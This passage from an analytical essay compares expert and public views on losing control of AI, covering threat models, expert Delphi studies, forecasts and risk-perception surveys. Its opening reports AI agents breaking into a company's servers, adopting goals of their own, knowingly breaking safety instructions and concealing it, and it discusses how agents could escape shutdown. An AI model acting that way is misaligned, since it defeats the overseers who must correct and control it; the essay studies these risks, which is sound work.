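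Part of that assessment is already out of date. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel said the incident showed that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. Its preliminary report in July had already warned that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, according to the news outlet Rudaw.

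The weakest part of the scenario is the step from an agent that breaks into a company's servers to one that nobody can ever stop. For a lasting loss of control, an agent would have to keep defeating defenders who learn from each incident and have AI tools of their own. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that warnings of extinction rarely give concrete steps from current capabilities to catastrophe. The objection is less convincing if agents are improving faster than defences, as the UN panel believes they are. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

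### Decisions that people cannot take back

People could also lose control without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary people have power partly because economies, states and cultures need their work, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to them.

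In one scenario, people gradually hand control to AI. This requires AI that is cheaper or better than people at most important tasks, and competition that puts anyone who declines to use it at a disadvantage. A bank, for example, might let AI approve small loans, then large ones, and finally set its lending policy. Experienced staff retire and the bank does not replace them. Its competitors do the same, and the regulator starts using AI to check decisions that its own employees can no longer follow. Every system may still be possible to switch off, but nobody dares to do it because payments would stop.

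Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and discuss related evidence under the heading of human autonomy. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment where 2,784 people labelled data with AI help, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. These findings make the early steps towards passive loss of control believable, but a hospital can retrain its doctors, and neither study shows a whole society becoming unable to reverse course.

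The hardest question for Kulveit and colleagues is why people would let this loss of control happen, since the change would be slow and visible, and voters and legislatures would still have the legal power to reverse it. AI differs from electricity, which societies depend on without having lost control to it, because AI can make decisions such as who gets a loan. The people who profit from automating those decisions may fight to keep them automated. If those people still direct the systems, the result is better described as a concentration of power than as a loss of control over AI. The two could be equally bad for everyone else, but they call for different remedies.

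### Competition that outruns supervision

The third threat model depends on several developers being close enough to overtake one another, and on safety work taking time or money. Suppose two companies must each choose between careful and rushed testing. If both are careful, each earns 3. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. If both rush, each earns 2. Each company earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 2 instead of 3. These earnings don't include the harm to everyone else.

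A company might shorten its tests, then give agents wider permissions before anyone has worked out how to monitor them. Its rivals might then do the same to avoid losing customers. In his speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio said that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies racing as an amplifier because it does not make a system uncontrollable on its own, but makes misuse, misalignment and gradual loss of human agency more likely and more severe. Rushing leaves developers less time to find misaligned goals and banks less time to keep their staff trained.

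Companies may have more reason to cooperate than the example suggests. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island because the backlash would hurt them all. They could form a jointly owned insurer that sets minimum standards and polices its members. In the example, if the expected backlash takes 2 off the earnings of any company that rushes, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. The expert was less confident about rivalry between countries, which have no common insurer or regulator.

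### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues studied how experts rank these dangers against other harms from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

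The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it could cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take cost-effective ones.

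The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misalignment, which the study describes as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
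| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | Below the top five | About 17% | 9% |

Misalignment is outside the top five risks for average severity, but experts thought it more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information is, even though false information is in the top five. The two measures can differ because average severity also counts lesser harms. For example, a risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe (level 5) and an 80% chance of minor harm (level 2) has an average severity of 2.6. A risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of substantial harm (level 3) averages 3.1, so it ranks higher despite being much less likely to end in catastrophe.

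When all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, a form of misuse, and 23.5% included power centralisation. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices. However, loss of control has no single rank because the study splits it across several of its 24 categories. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from both misaligned systems and malicious people. Handing decisions to AI comes under "loss of human agency and autonomy", and racing comes under "competitive dynamics".

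The experts expected pragmatic measures to help with all 24 risks. They estimated that the measures would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics and 8 for misalignment. This may mean that experts consider these problems fairly easy to reduce, but risks that start higher also have more room to fall. Even with the measures, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

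Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Combining these figures into an overall forecast would be wrong because the result depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but if they all came from the same underlying event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

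The researchers also warn that the panel may be more worried than AI experts in general. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may already be concerned about it, and specialists may be especially concerned about the risk they specialise in. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 completed the survey. Others came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked at a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

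Expertise in a risk does not make someone good at forecasting it, and Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. The definition of catastrophe also matters, because most people would not consider a $100 billion loss equal to a million deaths, and both are far short of human extinction.

### Older surveys and forecasts

Most forecasts of extinction, including all those compared here, predate the 2026 incidents. The largest sample comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

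Different respondents answered different versions of a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question named no cause and 10% when it specified that humans would be unable to control the AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the higher median may reflect the conjunction fallacy, as in YouGov's poll of the public. The two groups could also have differed by chance.

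Forecasting researchers have compared the predictions of specialists with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed strongly were asked to find out why.

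| Group | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | To 2030 | About 17% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues' AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power because humans can't control AI | No limit | 10% (median) |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
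| Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned group | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | To 2100 | 20% (median) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptical group | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | To 2100 | 0.12% (median) |

The 17% in the first row and the 0.38% in the fourth refer to different outcomes, because the 17% covers much smaller disasters. The last two rows are directly comparable and differ by a factor of more than 160.

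### Researchers who doubt the risk

Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers consider catastrophic outcomes implausible because they think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Some participants in the Delphi study argued that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects human values. Another replied that this hardly matters. If a coding agent deletes a company's database while completing a subtask, the company loses its data whether or not the agent had a goal of its own.

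In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the safety report, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that people can keep control by limiting access, monitoring systems and building in fail-safes, without first ensuring that every model has the right goals.

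Narayanan and Kapoor also think that treating loss of control as the top priority could do harm. Restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, for example, would concentrate power and make society more dependent on those companies' safeguards. They would rather help institutions withstand many kinds of failure.

Both sides can cite the summer's incidents. Ordinary security might have prevented several of the break-ins, which supports the claim that familiar methods of control can work. But leading AI companies failed to apply those methods properly in their own tests, so it is hard to be confident that thousands of less expert customers will do better.

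### Why the estimates differ so much

Two people can agree on the steps that would lead to a catastrophe and still make forecasts hundreds of times apart, because smaller differences in the probability they give each step compound. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each of which can happen only if the previous one has. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance would put the overall chance at 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 50% a step, the result is 3%, and at 25% it is 0.1%.

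Assumptions about how soon AI will become very capable seem especially important. Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups barely changed their minds after extended discussion. But when the question covered the next thousand years and also counted a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The broader outcome explains some of the convergence, but many sceptics evidently doubted that AI would cause such harm this century and were much less sure that it wouldn't in later centuries.

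The choice of experts matters too. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, everyone in the concerned group was a specialist, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Specialists may understand the technology better, or they may have chosen to specialise in AI risk because it already worried them. Superforecasters have better records, but mainly on questions that resolve within a few years. In the 2022 tournament, they thought it very unlikely that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but several did. The specialists also thought it unlikely, though less so. The superforecasters' error weakens any forecast that relies on slow progress, although it does not show that they are wrong about extinction.

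Researchers have no past cases of lost control from which to calculate a rate. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of one had been 20% a year, three years without one would still have been slightly more likely than not (0.8³, or 51%). The systems also change so quickly that researchers can learn little about the next generation of agents from a safe year with the current one. Reports of smaller failures can provide rates for the early steps in a scenario, as incident reports do in aviation, but researchers would still have to estimate the later steps by judgment.

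## Where public and expert judgments of AI agree and differ

Experts disagree so much about losing control of AI that there is no single expert view to compare with the public's. Psychologists had an easier task in the 1970s, when they compared how laypeople and experts judged hazards whose death tolls were known. The results of the best-known comparison are less favorable to the experts than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that experts judge risk by the evidence and laypeople by their feelings.

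### Nuclear power in the 1979 rankings

In a 1979 study, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how three lay groups and 15 experts ranked 30 hazards. The experts, who all assessed risks professionally, included an economist, a lawyer, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. The table gives the ranks of eight of these hazards, where 1 is the riskiest.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Club members | Experts |
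|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

All four groups ranked motor vehicles, handguns and smoking among their top five risks. Their best-known disagreement was about nuclear power, which two of the lay groups ranked first and the experts ranked 20th.

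The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups' ratings. Deaths therefore explained about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% in the lay groups'.

Laypeople ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk even though they thought it killed few people in a normal year. The typical estimate was 20 deaths a year among League members and 27 among students, both below the technical estimate of 100. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean expected annual deaths, while laypeople also counted the much higher toll they expected in a disastrous year. The high correlation between the experts' risk ratings and the death statistics shows that they knew the statistics, but not that they were right to leave everything else out.

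### Doubts about comparing experts with laypeople

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies of this kind in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001). They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the 1979 study, for instance, the same 15 experts rated all 30 hazards, so most of them had no expertise in most of what they judged. A regulator of hazardous materials, for example, had to rate the risk of mountain climbing.

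Later studies had a different problem because their experts and laypeople also differed in characteristics, such as gender, that are related to risk judgments regardless of training. If most of the experts are men, and men generally see less risk than women do, a gender difference may look like an effect of expertise.

The accuracy of public and expert risk judgments is harder to compare for AI than for hazards with known death rates. Researchers can check some judgments about AI against records, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong answers. But there is no death rate for loss of control over AI, so a survey can show that experts and the public disagree about that risk without showing which group is closer to the truth.

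### Two surveys of both groups

In two studies from 2024, researchers asked experts and the public the same questions about AI. For *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to destroying humanity. The journal *AI & Society* has since published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

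Each person rated 15 of the scenarios, chosen at random. They used six-point scales to judge how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The preprint gives these averages across all the scenarios:

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
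| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts generally expected AI to do more than the public did, and considered it less risky and more useful. But the two groups ranked the scenarios similarly, with average ratings that correlated at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value. None of the questions measured dread.

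A survey company recruited the public sample to resemble the German population. The expert sample is much weaker. The researchers emailed about 450 people, including their own academic contacts, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 77 lived in Germany and only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The rest said they were well informed (51) or had basic knowledge (11). About 78% of the expert sample were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, the kind of difference that worried Rowe and Wright.

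Pew Research Center surveyed a random sample of US adults and 1,013 AI experts, defined as people in the United States who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

Pew's results allow a partial test of Rowe and Wright's objection. Among men, 63% of the experts and 22% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect. Among women, the figures were 36% and 12%. The gap between experts and the public is large within each gender, so the number of men among the experts can't explain it. Differences in education or income might still explain part of it. People who earn their living from AI also have a reason to expect good things from it, and 76% of the experts thought it would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

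### Which harms worry each group most

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pew's experts, despite their optimism, were as likely as the public to be extremely or very concerned about some harms.

| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
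| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

The largest disagreement in the table is about jobs, but not because the experts doubt that AI can do people's work. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public, and 51% thought that today's AI would drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of the public. While 39% of experts expected job losses overall, only 25% were highly concerned about them. Some experts may expect new work to replace the old, or feel safe in their own jobs.

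Brauner and colleagues' scenarios cover a wider range of harms. The next table gives both groups' average ratings for nine of them.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| has its own consciousness | −51.7 | −10.7 | 27.4 | 51.0 |
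| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 | 23.3 | 39.3 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | 17.6 | 15.7 | 49.0 |
| can optimize itself | 58.0 | 45.0 | 30.4 | 43.0 |
| destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| supervises our private life | 61.1 | 55.6 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| knows everything about me | 34.6 | 43.8 | 74.4 | 60.8 |

On average, experts rated AI's risks lower than the public did, but there were exceptions. Experts saw more personal risk than the public did in an AI that knows everything about them. They were also more worried about AI dividing society (58.3 against 46.7). The two groups were almost equally alarmed about surveillance of private life.

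Both groups rated surveillance as a greater personal risk than the destruction of humanity, even though the latter would presumably kill them. They must have rated extinction lower because they considered it unlikely, so the ratings do not measure only how bad each outcome would be.

Neither survey gives a complete ranking of harms. Pew's list of concerns left out weapons and the concentration of power, which many experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study ranked among their top three risks. So the fact that experts and the public agree about misinformation and bias doesn't show that they would agree about the worst dangers.

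### How likely each group thinks loss of control is

The public and the experts were far apart on whether people would lose control of AI within ten years, averaging 18.1 and −24.2 on a scale whose six answer options correspond to −100, −60, −20, 20, 60 and 100. The public's average was close to the fourth option, the first on the "will happen" side, and the experts' was close to the third. For the destruction of humanity, the public's average was near the third option and the experts' was between the first and second. These averages are positions on a scale, so they can't be converted into probabilities or compared directly with forecasts such as a 5% chance of extinction.

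Each scenario received only about 25 expert ratings. If answers to one scenario vary as much as answers in the whole survey, the margin of error for the difference between the public and experts is about 28 points. The gaps for loss of control (42 points) and extinction (56 points) are both larger than that, but they are among the most extreme of 71 comparisons, and chance tends to exaggerate extreme results.

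Careless answers may explain part of the gap between the public and experts over extinction. Respondents also rated how good or bad each development would be if it came true. Almost everyone should give the destruction of humanity the lowest possible score, −100, but the experts' average was −80.8 and the public's was −43.4. Some people probably misread the question, clicked without thinking or avoided the ends of the scale. Such answers pull an average towards zero, so attentive members of the public may have considered extinction less likely than the public's average likelihood rating of −19.8.

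Random answers explain the result for loss of control less well, because they could shrink a negative average but would not make it positive. The evidence that the public expects AI to escape human control is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for its view of extinction.

### How each group weighs risks against benefits

Brauner and colleagues also examined how much each person's view of AI's risks and benefits contributed to their overall opinion of it. With the ratings converted to a scale from −1 to +1, their regressions gave these equations:

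experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Benefits counted for about three times as much as risks among the experts and about twice as much among the public. A risk rating 50 points higher on the original scale would lower the predicted value by about 18 points for a member of the public and 10 points for an expert.

The researchers present this as a second difference between the groups, in addition to their different ratings, but it explains very little of the gap in overall value. If the public had given the experts' average ratings for risk (0.193) and benefit (0.153), the public's equation would predict a value of −0.036 − 0.070 + 0.108, or almost zero, which is slightly higher than the experts' actual average of −0.04. The public is more negative because it thinks AI is riskier and less useful, so an expert who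 wants to change the public's mind would have to argue about those two things.

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. The affect heuristic would produce this pattern if laypeople relied more on a general feeling about AI. Experts, however, showed a stronger link between seeing benefit in AI and thinking the scenarios likely to happen (0.40, compared with 0.14 among the public). Experts may know which useful applications are close to working, or they may be hopeful about their own field.

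Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) analysed the public's answers alone in a companion paper, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that average ratings of risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the differences between scenarios in how good or bad people considered them. Averaging makes that figure much higher than it would be for individuals. How likely people thought a scenario was had no significant connection with how good or bad they considered it, so a person's strong dislike of the idea of uncontrollable AI is a poor guide to whether they expect it.

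### The steps people have in mind

People who agree that AI might escape control can imagine very different ways for it to happen. The German public thought it much more likely than the experts did that AI would become conscious or consider humans a threat. The experts thought it more likely that AI could improve itself. The threat models that AI researchers describe don't require AI to be conscious or hostile.

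Suppose Erin expects AI to become conscious and turn on its makers, as in a film. Farid expects a company to give a poorly trained agent access to its servers and then be unable to shut it down. Both would tell a pollster that they fear losing control of AI. Convincing evidence that computers can't be conscious would reassure Erin but not Farid. Strict limits on what agents can access would reassure Farid, though Erin might doubt that they could contain a conscious machine.

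We can't be sure that many people reason as Erin does, because the averages don't show whether the people who expected AI to become uncontrollable also expected it to become conscious. Someone could check this in the researchers' published data, but each participant rated 15 random scenarios, so only about 46 members of the public would have rated both.

A study of more ordinary failures better shows which causes people think of. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, many based on real incidents. In one, a person asks for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. Half of its readers saw only that request and wrote down what might go wrong. The others also read that the recipe included a cereal containing nuts, and judged how likely such a mistake was.

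Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named faults a user can see. About 28% of their answers mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned made-up information. They rarely mentioned malicious use or developers collecting data improperly. The few participants who didn't use generative AI raised data collection more often, and one described the technology as built on theft.

When participants read about specific failures, however, they tended to rate the ones caused by users as most likely. Everyone who read about students submitting AI-written essays rated it very likely. People may therefore accept a cause once they read about it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. The format also discouraged answers about misuse, since most scenarios cast participants as the chatbot's user, and few people imagine themselves as the wrongdoer. Misuse was the most common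 choice in the September Quinnipiac poll, which listed it as an option.

The sample was also unusual because 93% of participants used generative AI. None of the scenarios involved an agent escaping human control, so the study can't show what steps people would imagine in such a scenario.

Experts did not always agree on causes either. Li and colleagues asked eight specialists in responsible AI to check which type of failure each scenario illustrated, and four of them judged each scenario. At least three of the four accepted the intended explanation for 21 of the 24 scenarios. For the other three, the specialists disagreed about what had gone wrong even though they had read the same few sentences and definitions. They did not answer the public's survey, so the study can't show whether they would have named different failures than the public did.

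### How soon each group expects it

Part of the disagreement about control may be about timing. Brauner and colleagues asked only about the next ten years, so an expert who expects people to lose control of AI in 2045 should have answered that it will not happen, while a layperson who expects it in 2030 should have answered that it will. Their answers would be opposite, although both expect people to lose control of AI eventually.

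In the German study, the public leaned on average towards thinking that AI would be more intelligent than humans within ten years, while the experts leaned slightly against. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave an aggregate 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, well outside a ten-year window. But the experts in the German study thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs within the decade, and that it would be able to optimize itself in that time.

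A survey could separate beliefs about timing from beliefs about likelihood by asking for probabilities at several dates. For example, an expert might give loss of control a 2% chance by 2035 and a 20% chance by 2100, while a layperson says 20% for both. A survey that asked only about 2035 would make the layperson look ten times as worried, even though the two agree about 2100.

Both paired surveys also took place before AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Those incidents may have changed either group's views, and the reasons may differ because experts could read the technical reports.

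### Control over AI in one's own life

The public and the experts agreed more closely about personal control, with similar shares of each wanting more of it. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* gives the full set of answers.

| View of control over AI in their own lives | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Want more control | 55% | 57% |
| Comfortable with the control they have | 19% | 38% |
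| Unsure | 26% | 4% |

The groups differ more than the first row suggests. Among people who had an opinion, about 74% of the public and 60% of the experts wanted more control. Some 23% of the experts felt they already had a great deal or quite a bit of control, compared with 14% of the public.

Many people may be unsure because they don't notice how often they encounter AI. Among the experts, 79% thought that people in the United States interact with it at least several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they did. People are unlikely to ask to opt out of a system they don't know they are using. Even those who notice it may not be able to opt out. One expert interviewed by Pew wondered whether travelers could really refuse a facial scan at an airport and still catch their flight.

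Because these questions covered only personal control, the answers don't show that the two groups agree about losing control of AI systems.

### Who is to blame

People may give different answers when asked who causes a harm, who should prevent it, and who can be trusted to try. Li and colleagues describe one study in which people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users for harm caused by an algorithm, and another in which Americans gave governments and individuals more responsibility than companies for governing AI. These results are compatible, just as a person can blame the driver for a car crash and still think the government should set speed limits. Many of Li and colleagues' own participants wanted users and the public, as well as governments and companies, to help address AI's risks.

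The public and the experts Pew surveyed had fairly similar levels of trust. McClain and colleagues found that 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The shares with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly were 59% and 55%, respectively. Majorities of both groups also worried more about the government doing too little to regulate AI than about it doing too much.

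People can distrust AI companies for different reasons and want different remedies. Someone who thinks the companies' leaders are greedy might be satisfied with new leaders. A researcher who worries about competition between developers might believe the leaders mean well, but would still want rules that bind every company. Brauner and colleagues mention a small interview study in which public and expert views seem to have overlapped. The 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts interviewed raised concerns that included profit-driven development, and both groups wanted human oversight of important decisions.

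Neither paired survey asked who would be to blame if people lost control of AI, so nobody yet knows whether the public and experts would hold the same people responsible for it.

### How the choice of experts changes the result

Experts at universities are about as likely as the public to distrust AI companies, but experts at private companies are less likely to. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts at private companies. The gap between the public and experts on this question therefore depends on which experts a survey includes.

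The choice of experts matters even more for extinction. The median American's estimate in the earlier Rethink Priorities survey, about 15% by 2100, is roughly 40 times the superforecasters' estimate in the 2022 tournament and five times the estimate of the tournament's AI experts. But it is slightly below the 20% that the concerned specialists in Rosenberg and colleagues' project gave for existential catastrophe, a somewhat broader outcome. The public's most common answer, unlike its median, was lower than the tournament AI experts' estimate, at about 1%.

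A fairer comparison would use different experts for different parts of the problem. People who test AI agents are best placed to judge whether a model could copy itself to another company's servers. Security engineers know more about whether anyone would notice, and political scientists know more about whether a government would act in time. Brauner and colleagues recruited academic AI researchers, whose expertise is closest to that of the people who test agents. The conferences Pew drew on covered policy and ethics as well as engineering, but Pew's headline figures combine all the experts into one group.

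## What weight public fear should have in governing AI

A government that knows most of its citizens fear losing control of AI has to decide how far to act on that fear. Fear can reveal what people value, but it can also come from a factual mistake, and it rarely shows which rule to adopt. Legal scholars and psychologists have argued about this for decades, mostly over chemicals and nuclear power. Their arguments apply only partly to AI, because experts agree much less about its dangers than about those of chemicals and nuclear power.

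### Whether fear becomes demand for rules

People who see more risk in AI tend to want it restricted. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from May–July 2023. Respondents rated on seven-point scales whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them personally, other Americans or future generations. The average of these four answers measured perceived risk. Respondents also said whether they supported slowing AI development, and whether they supported bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

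Among people with similar demographics and levels of trust, those whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points) tended to score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and about 1 point higher on support for bans. Demographics and trust explained 28% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 20% for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

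On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. But people who trust the government on AI also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust companies tend to want fewer rules. Among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more wanted more restrictions. The questions about trust in government were mostly about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so they come close to measuring institutional control. People may be more willing to ask for rules when they think the government could enforce them.

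The survey by Bullock and colleagues is good evidence that fear of AI and demand for rules go together, but weak evidence that frightening people would make them demand rules. All the answers came from one survey, so the study could not test what caused what. People may want bans because they see danger, or they may agree that AI is dangerous because they already want to stop it. Agreeing with any statement about risk or bans also meant opposing AI, so people who tend to agree with survey statements would make the link look stronger. Respondents also gave up nothing by supporting a ban.

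### Fear and support for military AI

Fear of AI does not always lead people to want less of it. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The mildest was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated AI's risks to society, including job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

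People who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before collecting any data. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support on a seven-point scale, after the researchers accounted for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and other views. This link is small compared with the one for perceived benefits (0.45 points), but the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

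Jungherr and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who rated AI as riskier also supported military AI more. These people may think that rival countries are building AI weapons and want their own army to keep up. Or a high risk rating may mean that a person considers AI powerful and important. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to everything. That could also explain another unexpected result, that people with more confidence in international rules supported military AI more.

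Respondents still cared about human control. The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, and people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept it. But people who saw more risk in AI in general were more supportive even of this weapon.

The two studies covered different policies, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that a government can't infer what people want from how frightened they are. A politician could cite the same fear to argue for a treaty limiting AI weapons or for a bigger budget to build them.

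### Filtering fear through experts

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued that public fear often leads governments to spend money on the wrong dangers. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described a case from his own court about a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already mostly clean. Treating the remaining soil would cost $9.3 million and make it safe for children to eat small amounts on 245 days a year instead of 70.

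Breyer thought that public alarm, reactions in Congress and regulators' cautious assumptions reinforced each other. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, who would compare risks across government and move money to where it would save more lives.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a psychological argument for such a filter. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and give little attention to how unlikely it is, a tendency he calls probability neglect. He cited a 2001 experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks.

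| Outcome to avoid | Typical payment for a 1% chance | Typical payment for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

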